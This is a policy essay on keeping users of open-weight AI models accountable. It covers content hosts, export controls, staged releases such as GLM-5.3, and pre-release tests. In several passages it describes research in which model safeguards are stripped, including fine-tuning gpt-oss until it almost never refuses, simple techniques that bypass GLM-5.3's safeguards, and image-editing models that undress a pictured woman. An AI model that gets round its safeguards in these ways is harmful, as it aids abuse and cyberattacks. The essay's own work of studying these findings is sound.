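An inference provider runs open-weight models on servers it controls and sells access to them. A cloud provider rents out servers and leaves the customer to install the model.

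### What hosts forbid and remove

Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), before uploading files, users must also "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use those files to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

Hugging Face changed its terms to include this duty after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned it that Australians were using models from its site to make child abuse material. Australian standards that took effect in December 2024 apply to "model distribution platforms", which eSafety's *Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) defines as services hosting models that their users upload. Hugging Face must now enforce the new terms when it learns of a breach, or risk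 penalties of up to A$49.5 million. eSafety could do this from abroad because Hugging Face is a known company with a business to protect.

However, uploaders may not know how to comply. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who make image models as a hobby or side project. Most supported rules against explicit harms, but they said they had no clear way to verify that a model was safe.

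Hugging Face relies heavily on its users to report bad models. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a feature for flagging models, which the company can then make less visible, gate, have made private or disable. Its *Moderation* page explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. This is a bad arrangement for a woman who has just found a model made to produce nude pictures of her. In a July letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how someone in that position should notify it.

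The company's removals haven't always been consistent either. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden.

### What happened after payment firms put pressure on Civitai

In May 2025 Civitai announced a ban on models of real people under pressure from payment processors. A processor can threaten to stop handling a site's payments without knowing anything about a particular model, and the site then has to find the models itself.

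Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Its users had already begun organising on Discord to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they downloaded the models and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that one prolific uploader mentioned the archive project in their profile. When the article came out, Hugging Face hadn't banned that uploader or the other prolific ones Transformer had reviewed. The company replied that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines".

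The roughly 5,000 re-uploads on Hugging Face amount to only about a seventh of the 34,439 models that Hawkins and colleagues counted under Civitai's "Celebrity" tag in December 2024, though the two counts don't cover exactly the same models. The archivists probably saved the popular models first, so the ban seems to have made many obscure models harder to find, while many of the most popular ones moved to another host.

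Pressure from payment firms has drawbacks. No court or legislature decided what Civitai should ban, and a ban on all models of real people also removes models of people who had agreed to them.

### When the host also runs the model

Hugging Face lets its members publish Spaces, small web applications that let visitors run a model in the browser without installing anything. When it hosts Spaces, the company is much closer to an inference provider than to a file store.

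Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the watchdog AI Forensics, used a language model to read the source code of nearly 500 popular Spaces that generate images or video. Only 3% had code to check the output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. They also gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plain instruction to undress her, and seven complied.

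To find out what people ask for, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different submissions in a week. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor.

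Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces for sexual images. This is doubtful. Every request failed, so one user may have tried several wordings, each counted separately. But the experiment does show that whoever operates a Space can see every prompt.

Hugging Face has reportedly said that it is technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform, and Hassan asked it to explain why. Even if the company is right, it could test the Spaces themselves. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that does this automatically and identifies the Spaces that can produce such images.

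### What EU law requires of hosts

*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred these findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. The Commission said it was examining them. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.

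The Digital Services Act covers companies that store content for their users. They must let people report illegal content, act on the reports and give reasons when they remove something. A host isn't liable for a user's illegal content until it knows about it, and must then act quickly. The Act doesn't impose a general duty to monitor content. Hugging Face's policy lets users take moderation disputes to a certified out-of-court body, an option the Act created, so the company seems to accept that the Act applies to it.

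The Act is much less clear about when a model counts as illegal content. A photograph of child abuse is illegal in itself, but a general image model that can generate such an image can also generate millions of lawful ones. A model advertised for undressing a named woman is easier to call illegal, but no court appears to have ruled on either kind of model. A host that receives a complaint about a model may not know whether the law requires it to do anything.

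The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced a newer, more specific rule in the AI Act, which bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that it covers systems designed for this purpose and systems without reasonable safeguards against it. A Hugging Face Space that undresses people in images looks very much like a prohibited system, but it isn't settled whether Hugging Face or the member who built the Space would be responsible. A file of weights that somebody still has to install may not be a "system" at all.

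### Code repositories and app stores

eSafety, the Australian regulator, wanted GitHub to meet the same standards as Hugging Face. In 2025 correspondence included in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub argued that it isn't a model host. It said that it blocks files over 100 mebibytes, and that even its separate service for large files has a limit of 2 to 5 gibibytes. It also said that because it doesn't run the models, it couldn't detect misuse or enforce many of the duties.

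eSafety rejected this. The standard covers any service that allows users to upload models, however badly suited it is to the purpose, and users can split a model into several files. The regulator added that Stable Diffusion 1.5, or something substantially the same, still seemed to be available on GitHub even if the original was gone.

GitHub can see how a project presents itself, although it is right that it can't see what people do with a model at home. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy considers how the makers configure and market a project, what the documentation describes and which sites the project links to. Under this policy, GitHub could remove many of the openly malicious applications that 10a Labs found on the site, but the ambiguous ones would be much harder to judge.

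App stores can also remove the most obvious tools. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that, in tests so far, blatant sexualisation tools have been hard to find in Apple's and Google's stores. But people can use a website instead. One British company's three nudify services received about 100,000 visits a month from Australia until a formal warning from eSafety led the company to withdraw them from the country.

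### Why the size of a model matters

Large models are easier to regulate after release because most people can't run them at home. The memory needed to hold a model's weights is roughly

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight / 8

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
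| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Compression moves a model to the right in this table, usually with some loss of quality. A laptop can hold the smallest model, but even at 4 bits the largest would need seven processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, plus extra memory for the text it is working on.

Cloud providers have records of who rents this hardware, but these are less useful than an inference provider's records because cloud providers normally don't look at what customers do on the servers. An inference provider receives every prompt, and Partnership on AI notes that it can monitor use much as an application developer can. The inference provider can also watermark the text it generates.

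A good deal of open-weight use passes through identifiable companies. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models account for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to model providers. In late 2024 their share of its traffic was below 2%. These figures exclude everyone who runs a model privately, but they show that many people pay for the convenience of using a provider instead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls and focus on the firms that provide access to models.

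A fraudster doesn't need the largest model to write convincing messages, and private hardware is getting cheaper. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that hardware costs fall by about 30% a year. At that rate, the $200,000 worth of processors needed today for Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $34,000 in five years. Rental records will therefore become less useful to regulators each year for any given model, though people will still have to rent hardware to run new, larger models as they appear.

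### Customer checks and export controls

The US government has tried to make cloud and chip companies check their customers, mainly to limit China's access to computing power. A Biden-era proposal to make cloud companies report on foreign customers never took effect. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows some chip exports to China only if the recipient screens remote users. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China was getting around the chip controls by renting computing power through the cloud.

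A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip capacity. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 processors, which score about 15,800 each.

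A criminal who rents eight processors to run an altered model would be far below that threshold. The rule also depends on where a company is headquartered, not on what it does with a model. It wasn't designed to catch misuse, though it may lead data centres to keep better customer records, which could help an investigator later.

Controls on the weights themselves have largely not covered open models. According to National Law Review, US export rules don't apply to published technology, so a January 2025 control on model weights excluded open ones. The government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the wider rule containing that control, and it formally removed the control in November 2026.

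In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. A dispute over two closed models shows how effective a chokepoint can be. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The government could send a similar order to an inference provider that runs an open-weight model.

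Just Security objects to export controls on open models because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, which would end open access. The controls would also do little about domestic misuse. A developer's government can still restrict future releases. China has proposed export controls, which worry companies that depend on its open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the option of stopping open releases.

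### Does restriction push misuse out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models can make them harder to oversee. If governments close the legal routes and offer no supervised alternative, people will turn to informal copies, foreign providers and smuggled chips. Activity that was at least partly auditable then becomes impossible to audit.

The evidence for this is uneven. Smuggling does happen, and American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. But employees secretly using popular services doesn't show where criminals would go if an open model were banned. The models that moved from Civitai to Hugging Face are a closer comparison, and they went from one public site to another.

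Private sharing is already common. Of the 19 people Kang and colleagues interviewed, 12 shared models on private Discord servers, and six of those 12 listed their models nowhere else. The researchers recruited largely through Discord, so the true proportion is probably lower. Some creators preferred these servers because they felt less exposed there than on a large public site. If hosts become stricter, more people may move to private servers.

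Gomes would instead put controls in the chips. A secure component in the chip could produce a signed record, called an attestation, of what the chip is running. Chips could also limit the computing power available to any job without such a record. Weights could then circulate freely, and oversight would happen wherever someone ran them.

This would weaken the privacy that draws hospitals and banks to open weights, because a chip that reports on its owner's work could reveal a great deal to outsiders. Somebody would also have to decide which jobs to approve, and a government could use the same mechanism against journalists or dissidents. Gomes acknowledges that the proposal must address civil liberties, older chips that lack the component, and the difficulty of checking records from so many machines.

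A limit on computing power that allowed ordinary work would almost certainly also allow someone to remove a model's safeguards. Gomes cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove them in minutes.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US should outlaw open models that fail a safety assessment. Anyone who wanted such a model would need a host like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon, and American law can reach both. MacCarthy says a ban doesn't have to stop everyone to be worthwhile, since governments ban guns and child abuse images knowing that some people will break the law. Ordinary users would be as reluctant to get a model from the dark web as to buy anything else there.

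MacCarthy is wrong that people always need one of these companies, because they can pass small models around privately and run them on a laptop. The broader argument still holds for casual misuse. Someone who uploads a classmate's photograph to a free website may well give up if they instead have to find a banned file, install it and learn to use it. Nobody seems to have measured how many would. The case for restricting hosts is much weaker for skilled attackers, who need to get a copy only once.

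A US ban could make Hugging Face delete a model but would have no direct force over Alibaba's ModelScope in China. MacCarthy considers this lack of reach abroad the real enforcement problem. He proposes that the US and China cooperate on a narrow set of shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as they already do against child abuse networks and online scam centres.

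## Does releasing a model in stages preserve accountability?

A developer can keep track of a model's users for a while by waiting to publish the weights. In a staged release, it might first give access to a few security companies, then sell the model as a hosted service, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use it. Users stay identifiable only until somebody else has a copy of the weights. After that, the developer still has whatever it learned about the model, and other people still have any defences they built in the meantime.

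### From GPT-2 to the Llama leak

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the largest in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had published their own model of the same size.

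Anyone could download each of these versions. Releasing them in stages gave OpenAI nine months, but it never knew who its users were, apart from a few research partners.

Later proposals focused more on who gets access. Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, set out a scale in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted services, APIs and downloadable weights to fully open models. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe each point on the scale as a trade-off between control and openness.

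In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then get a copy. Meta's list of approved researchers no longer included everyone who had the model.

### What the developer knows at each stage

| Stage | Whom the developer can identify | What it can see | What it can withdraw |
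|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers using its servers | Named organisations | Prompts, answers and test reports | Access |
| Monitored API | Account holders | Prompts and answers | Access |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Account holders | Prompts, answers and training data | Access, including to the fine-tuned model |
| Gated download | People it approved | Nothing after the download | Future downloads only |
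| Open weights | Nobody reliably | Nothing directly | Nothing |

The developer loses most of its control at the gated download, one stage before the weights are officially open. It knows who received the first copies, but it can't take them back or see how the recipients use them. If a copy leaks, the developer can't tell who else has the weights.

The earlier stages have weaknesses too. An account holder may have given a false name, since providers often do little to verify identities. People who plan to commit a crime can also avoid the monitored stages, as some members of child abuse forums already avoid hosted models.

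This affects how much a developer can learn from watching its users. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering hosted fine-tuning as a step towards open weights should normally leave the training data unrestricted. They reason that malicious users would then have little incentive to disguise their data, so the developer would see realistic misuse. But those users would still leave a record under an account, which they can avoid by waiting if they know the weights will be released in two weeks.

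### Thinking Machines' proposal

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July 2026, explains the purpose of each stage. The American company had recently released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after its own staff and four outside organisations had tested them. It wants to publish stronger models but accepts that publishing them indiscriminately would be unsafe.

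Under its proposal, a small group of defenders first uses the model through an API. They look for weaknesses in their own systems and fix them before attackers have the same tool. Vetted defenders can then fine-tune the model to build better protection. The company cites as an example the team that won a US government contest in automated cyber defence with a model it had fine-tuned to find and repair software flaws.

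Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internal workings, which an ordinary API hides. Before releasing the weights, the developer gives the public monitored access and can see which kinds of misuse are likely once the controls are gone.

One stage of this plan is hosted fine-tuning. Users can train the model on their own data and even write their own training procedure, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines says this captures most of the benefits of openness. It allows worse misuse than an ordinary API, but the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

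The plan doesn't commit the company to releasing the weights at the end. Each stage should widen access only if the evidence supports it, and a model that is too risky today may become safe to release once defences have improved. The company acknowledges that it hasn't settled four matters:

- what evidence should justify moving to the next stage
- how uncertainty should affect that decision
- which changes in capability or accessibility should pause the process
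- how to measure whether society is ready

Evidence from the early stages of a release can be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer runs a monitored API for a month and suspends 200 accounts for trying to write malware. It could conclude that its monitoring works, but it will lose that monitoring when it releases the weights. If it finds no misuse, the model may be harmless, or the people it should worry about may be waiting for the weights. Neither result clearly supports release, so a developer that hasn't decided in advance what would stop it can treat almost any result as a reason to proceed.

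Thinking Machines says it will publish a more detailed framework that includes stop conditions. In November, Tse and colleagues went a little further by sorting models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model's weights, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one, which crosses set limits in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But developers are supposed to make one overall judgement of how much risk is acceptable, based on the model's abilities, its likely users, where they will run it and how well society could cope, so two honest developers could easily disagree.

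Time on an API can turn a yellow model green only if something changes during that time. The developer might alter the model, defenders might fix the systems it could attack, or another developer might publish an equally capable model, so that releasing this one adds little risk.

### What happened with GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, and it wanted time to test and strengthen the safety controls. Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

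Z.ai said on the Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". The gains were largest in exploitation (turning a flaw into a working attack). On ExploitBench, a test of this skill, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2.

KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement and after the announced date had passed, but Axios mentions only a two-week delay, which fits 28 August. It is less clear how long the partners had exclusive access to the model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, say that vetted partners got access first, followed by wider access through an API and finally the release of the weights. But KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says that only the most sensitive cybersecurity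 functions were limited to partners and verified users. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights were released, lists subscriptions to the model from $18 a month.

The same article reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, without waiting for the larger one. People had already been using Flash on OpenRouter, under the name Ox Alpha, without knowing who had made it.

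#### Did the two weeks change anything?

There is little public evidence that they did. The cyber scores on the model's page after release are the same as the ones Z.ai announced on 14 August. If the company altered the model in between, it didn't publish new scores. The page also gives no results from the security partners' tests. GLM-5.2 had the permissive MIT licence and KIberblick notes that GLM-5.3 doesn't, but nothing links this change to what the partners found.

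Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They cite the company's statement of 14 August, which came out before the two weeks had begun. Z.ai's staff would know what happened next, but outsiders have to rely on what the staff say.

In an outside test a month later, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so others should repeat the test. Z.ai's partners may also have found problems that the company fixed quietly. Even strong safeguards would have had limited value once the weights were released. Axios reports that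 Z.ai acknowledged it wouldn't be able to control how people modify or use the model.

Two weeks also seems too short for a government assessment. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its release. It published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out. Both assessments came too late to influence the decision about release.

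Another Chinese developer, Moonshot, left a similar gap. The Next Web reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, having removed cyberattack material from the training data. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 4 November, 12 days later. The dates alone don't show whether Moonshot used the time for safety testing. A developer also has a commercial reason to sell access for a while before rivals can offer the same model.

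#### From named partners to anonymous downloads

Z.ai keeps a public register of security flaws found with its models, which shows how much easier it is to identify users before the weights are released. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the register listed 2,436 flaws on 18 August and named the organisations that had submitted them. Two companies and laboratories at two universities accounted for 86% of the flaws. If one of them had misused its access, Z.ai would have known whom to ask.

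By early September the Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, along with 3 fine-tunes and 37 compressed versions. Z.ai can't tell from these counts who has the model or what they do with it.

The model has 753 billion weights and, according to KIberblick, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, so an inference provider or cloud company may still be able to identify many of its users. Z.ai can't identify them, and a well-funded criminal group could avoid those companies by buying the hardware.

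### What does a delay buy?

Delaying a model's wider release gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same model. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is the best example so far. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The researchers consider GLM-5.3 similarly capable, so by their assessment the defenders had a head start of about five months.

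That agrees with an independent estimate by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models in July. On short tests of particular hacking skills, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. Open models therefore trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

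Defenders with access to the best closed models thus already have several months' warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Another two weeks lengthens that warning by 7% to 12%. The extra time is more useful to defenders who lack that access and first see these abilities in an open model.

Two weeks is also short compared with the time it takes to repair software. Security researchers commonly give the makers of a program 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. On 18 August, ten days before the weights came out, only 53 of the 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's register had been disclosed. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which usually means maintainers are still working on a fix or users haven't had time to install it. Some of these flaws were probably still open to attack when GLM-5.3 became public.

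The gap also depends on the skill. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than the leading closed models. On ExploitBench, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's best model. The hardest part of ExploitBench is running code of the model's own choosing on a target. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint evaluation by US and UK government institutes in which Kimi K3, an earlier open model, never did this in 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did it 20 times on average.

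A developer deciding how long to wait should therefore compare its model with the open models people can already download. By Z.ai's figures, Kimi K3 had scored 80.0% on CyberGym, so withholding GLM-5.3 kept little flaw-finding ability from attackers. Exploitation ability was worth delaying because the gap was larger, with GLM-5.3 scoring 54.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%.

Delaying a model's release only works while nobody else publishes a comparable one. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. This happened to OpenAI with GPT-2, when two graduates published a comparable model before OpenAI had finished its staged release.

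### Giving out only part of a model

Some methods let people run a model, or part of it, on their own machines without having a complete working copy. Casper and colleagues discuss three of them as possible steps before open release.

In split deployment, the user's computer runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The user needs the server for every answer, so the developer can require an account and cut off access. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers or train a substitute for them. This is easy when the hidden part is small, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would need to withhold to make an attack prohibitively expensive.

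Split deployment is also slow. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token requires an exchange between the two machines. If an exchange takes a twentieth of a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 50 seconds longer than it would on one machine.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so a copied file won't run elsewhere. A developer could know which machines can run its model, though it would still need sales or rental records to identify their owners. The chips are specialised, and smaller developers may not be able to afford such a system. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to be useful in niche applications at best.

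The third method uses homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. The developer publishes an encrypted model, but only the developer can encrypt the inputs, so every user has to go through its API. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger.

All three methods help with accountability because they keep users dependent on the developer, but that dependence also removes much of what people want from open weights. A hospital that chose an open model to keep patient data in the building wouldn't want to send intermediate calculations to the developer's server. Researchers are working on ways to hide users' inputs from the server in split systems. If they succeed, the hospital's data will be safer, but the developer will be less able to notice misuse. The developer could still close an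 account after a complaint.

### Stopping before the weights are public

A developer that wants to keep its users accountable has to withhold the model's weights. OpenAI and Anthropic withhold the weights of their models most capable of cyberattacks, and they require organisations to register to use them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this lasting restriction with Z.ai's temporary one.

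Toh and Jain would make staged release a general rule, with three tiers run by regulators instead of developers. Anyone could download models made for learning, even anonymously. Models for research and business would require registration and usage records as they became more capable. The most powerful models would never be available for public download, and only vetted organisations could use them, with every use logged. Regulators would judge a model by its abilities, how independently it acts, the field it works in and its intended use, and would place it in the highest tier indicated by any of these.

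This would preserve the developer's power to check, monitor and cut off its customers. But it would deny the strongest models to hospitals that can't send data outside, researchers without the right connections and countries that don't want to depend on a foreign company. It would also hold only the users of restricted models to account. If open models continue to catch up within four to seven months, a criminal who can't register for the best model can soon download one nearly as good, unless every leading developer in every country follows the same rule.

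When a developer does release the weights, the stages can still leave a useful record of its conduct. Testers' reports, API logs and notes on the final decision show what the developer knew about the model's dangers before it gave up control. The lawsuit against Stability AI depends heavily on this kind of evidence. A company that went straight to open weights might have little to show a court. Z.ai presumably has its partners' reports on GLM-5.3, and a regulator could ask to see them if someone uses the model in a serious attack.

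## What can be tested or built in before the weights are released?

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can test how dangerous other people could make the model. It can also leave hazardous material out of the training data, or train the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. These changes to training affect every copy, so they can reduce harm even when nobody can identify the people using the model. A test reduces harm only if the developer acts on a bad result, but either way it leaves a record of what the developer knew.

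### Why refusal rates are a poor guide

Developers of open models have usually reported how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal tests measure only the published version of a model, which an attacker can change.

OpenAI researchers gave the company's gpt-oss-120b model written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. It scored zero because it refused to answer. They then trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above 20%, roughly the level of a human expert on the same questions.

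Most criminals couldn't do this kind of training themselves, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download and run. A developer that worries mainly about amateurs therefore still has to consider what experts could make for them. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the closed model's developer can still control how people use it.

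### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, relevant data and at least $1 million to spend on computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. The researchers then trained gpt-oss as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's own training methods, which are probably better than those most real attackers would have.

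The researchers easily cut the model's refusal rate to almost zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions. They also trained it for biology, with access to a web browser, and separately for hacking.

OpenAI compared the gpt-oss results with those of its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below "High" capability. A model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A version of gpt-oss weaker than o3 should therefore also be below "High".

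In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other tests. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open model. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models.

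The hacking results were weaker. The researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges, but its score on harder ones barely changed. In five simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker can make that many attempts on software running on their own computer, but that many on someone else's live system would probably attract attention.

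OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models in the same way, so it compared a fine-tuned gpt-oss with ordinary versions of its rivals. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little danger. But the comparison didn't show how dangerous the rivals could become with the same fine-tuning.

The researchers also acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools. Attackers have no deadline, and the weights of gpt-oss will still be available when better tools and training methods exist, so a worst-case test done in 2025 can't establish the worst case for later years.

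#### What the outside reviewers could see

METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR regarded one as only partly addressed.

METR asked for clear criteria for when a model has reached High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't tell METR what they were. Outsiders can therefore see how the model scored but not which score would have stopped the release.

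OpenAI also controlled much of the review. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only steps that OpenAI could complete in 14 business days. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

The review also left out one plausible way for gpt-oss to become more dangerous. A biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the new weights. Someone with few resources could then download a much more capable model than they could have made themselves. METR notes that OpenAI's definition of the attacker excluded this case.

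These tests contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss but didn't make the model less dangerous. They would have prevented harm only if a worse result had led OpenAI to withhold the weights. For accountability, they are mainly useful as a record. If someone commits a serious attack with gpt-oss, a court can examine which attacker OpenAI prepared for, how the model scored and which advice the company rejected. OpenAI lists the recommendations it didn't adopt in an appendix to the model card.

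Passing a safety test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

### What Thinking Machines disclosed about Inkling

Thinking Machines did a similar test before it released Inkling in July 2026. The company trained versions of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It found that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open models offered.

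This seems to have been a narrower test than OpenAI's. Thinking Machines describes training the models to stop refusing, but it doesn't mention training them to be better at biology or hacking. In OpenAI's experiment, some of the gains in biology came from greater ability, not just greater willingness to answer. A determined attacker might therefore get more out of Inkling than Thinking Machines did.

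Of the four outside organisations that tested Inkling, only FAR.AI looked for dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, and Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage.

Thinking Machines published its conclusions about the altered versions of Inkling but not their scores. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does give the published model's scores on two safety tests, FORTRESS and StrongREJECT. On FORTRESS's adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for the closed model Claude Fable 5. These scores may help a company that wants to build a chatbot on Inkling, but they are much less useful for predicting what a criminal could do after removing the model's refusals.

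Outsiders can repeat the test because they have the weights, but they would need powerful hardware, since even the compressed version of Inkling requires at least 600 gigabytes of memory. If an independent laboratory found a serious danger that the company had missed, the finding would be evidence about the quality of the original test, but it would come too late to stop the release.

The model card also advises companies that use Inkling to test it for their own purposes and to add filters. This advice could matter in a dispute with a careless deployer, because it shows the deployer had a warning. It won't affect someone who wants the model to be harmful.

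### Why small added risks can become large

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly by marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus for judging open releases this way, by comparison with existing alternatives such as closed models and other technologies. In simple terms:

marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it doesn't

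This is a sensible way to assess a single decision. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one will deny hospitals and researchers its benefits without making anyone much safer.

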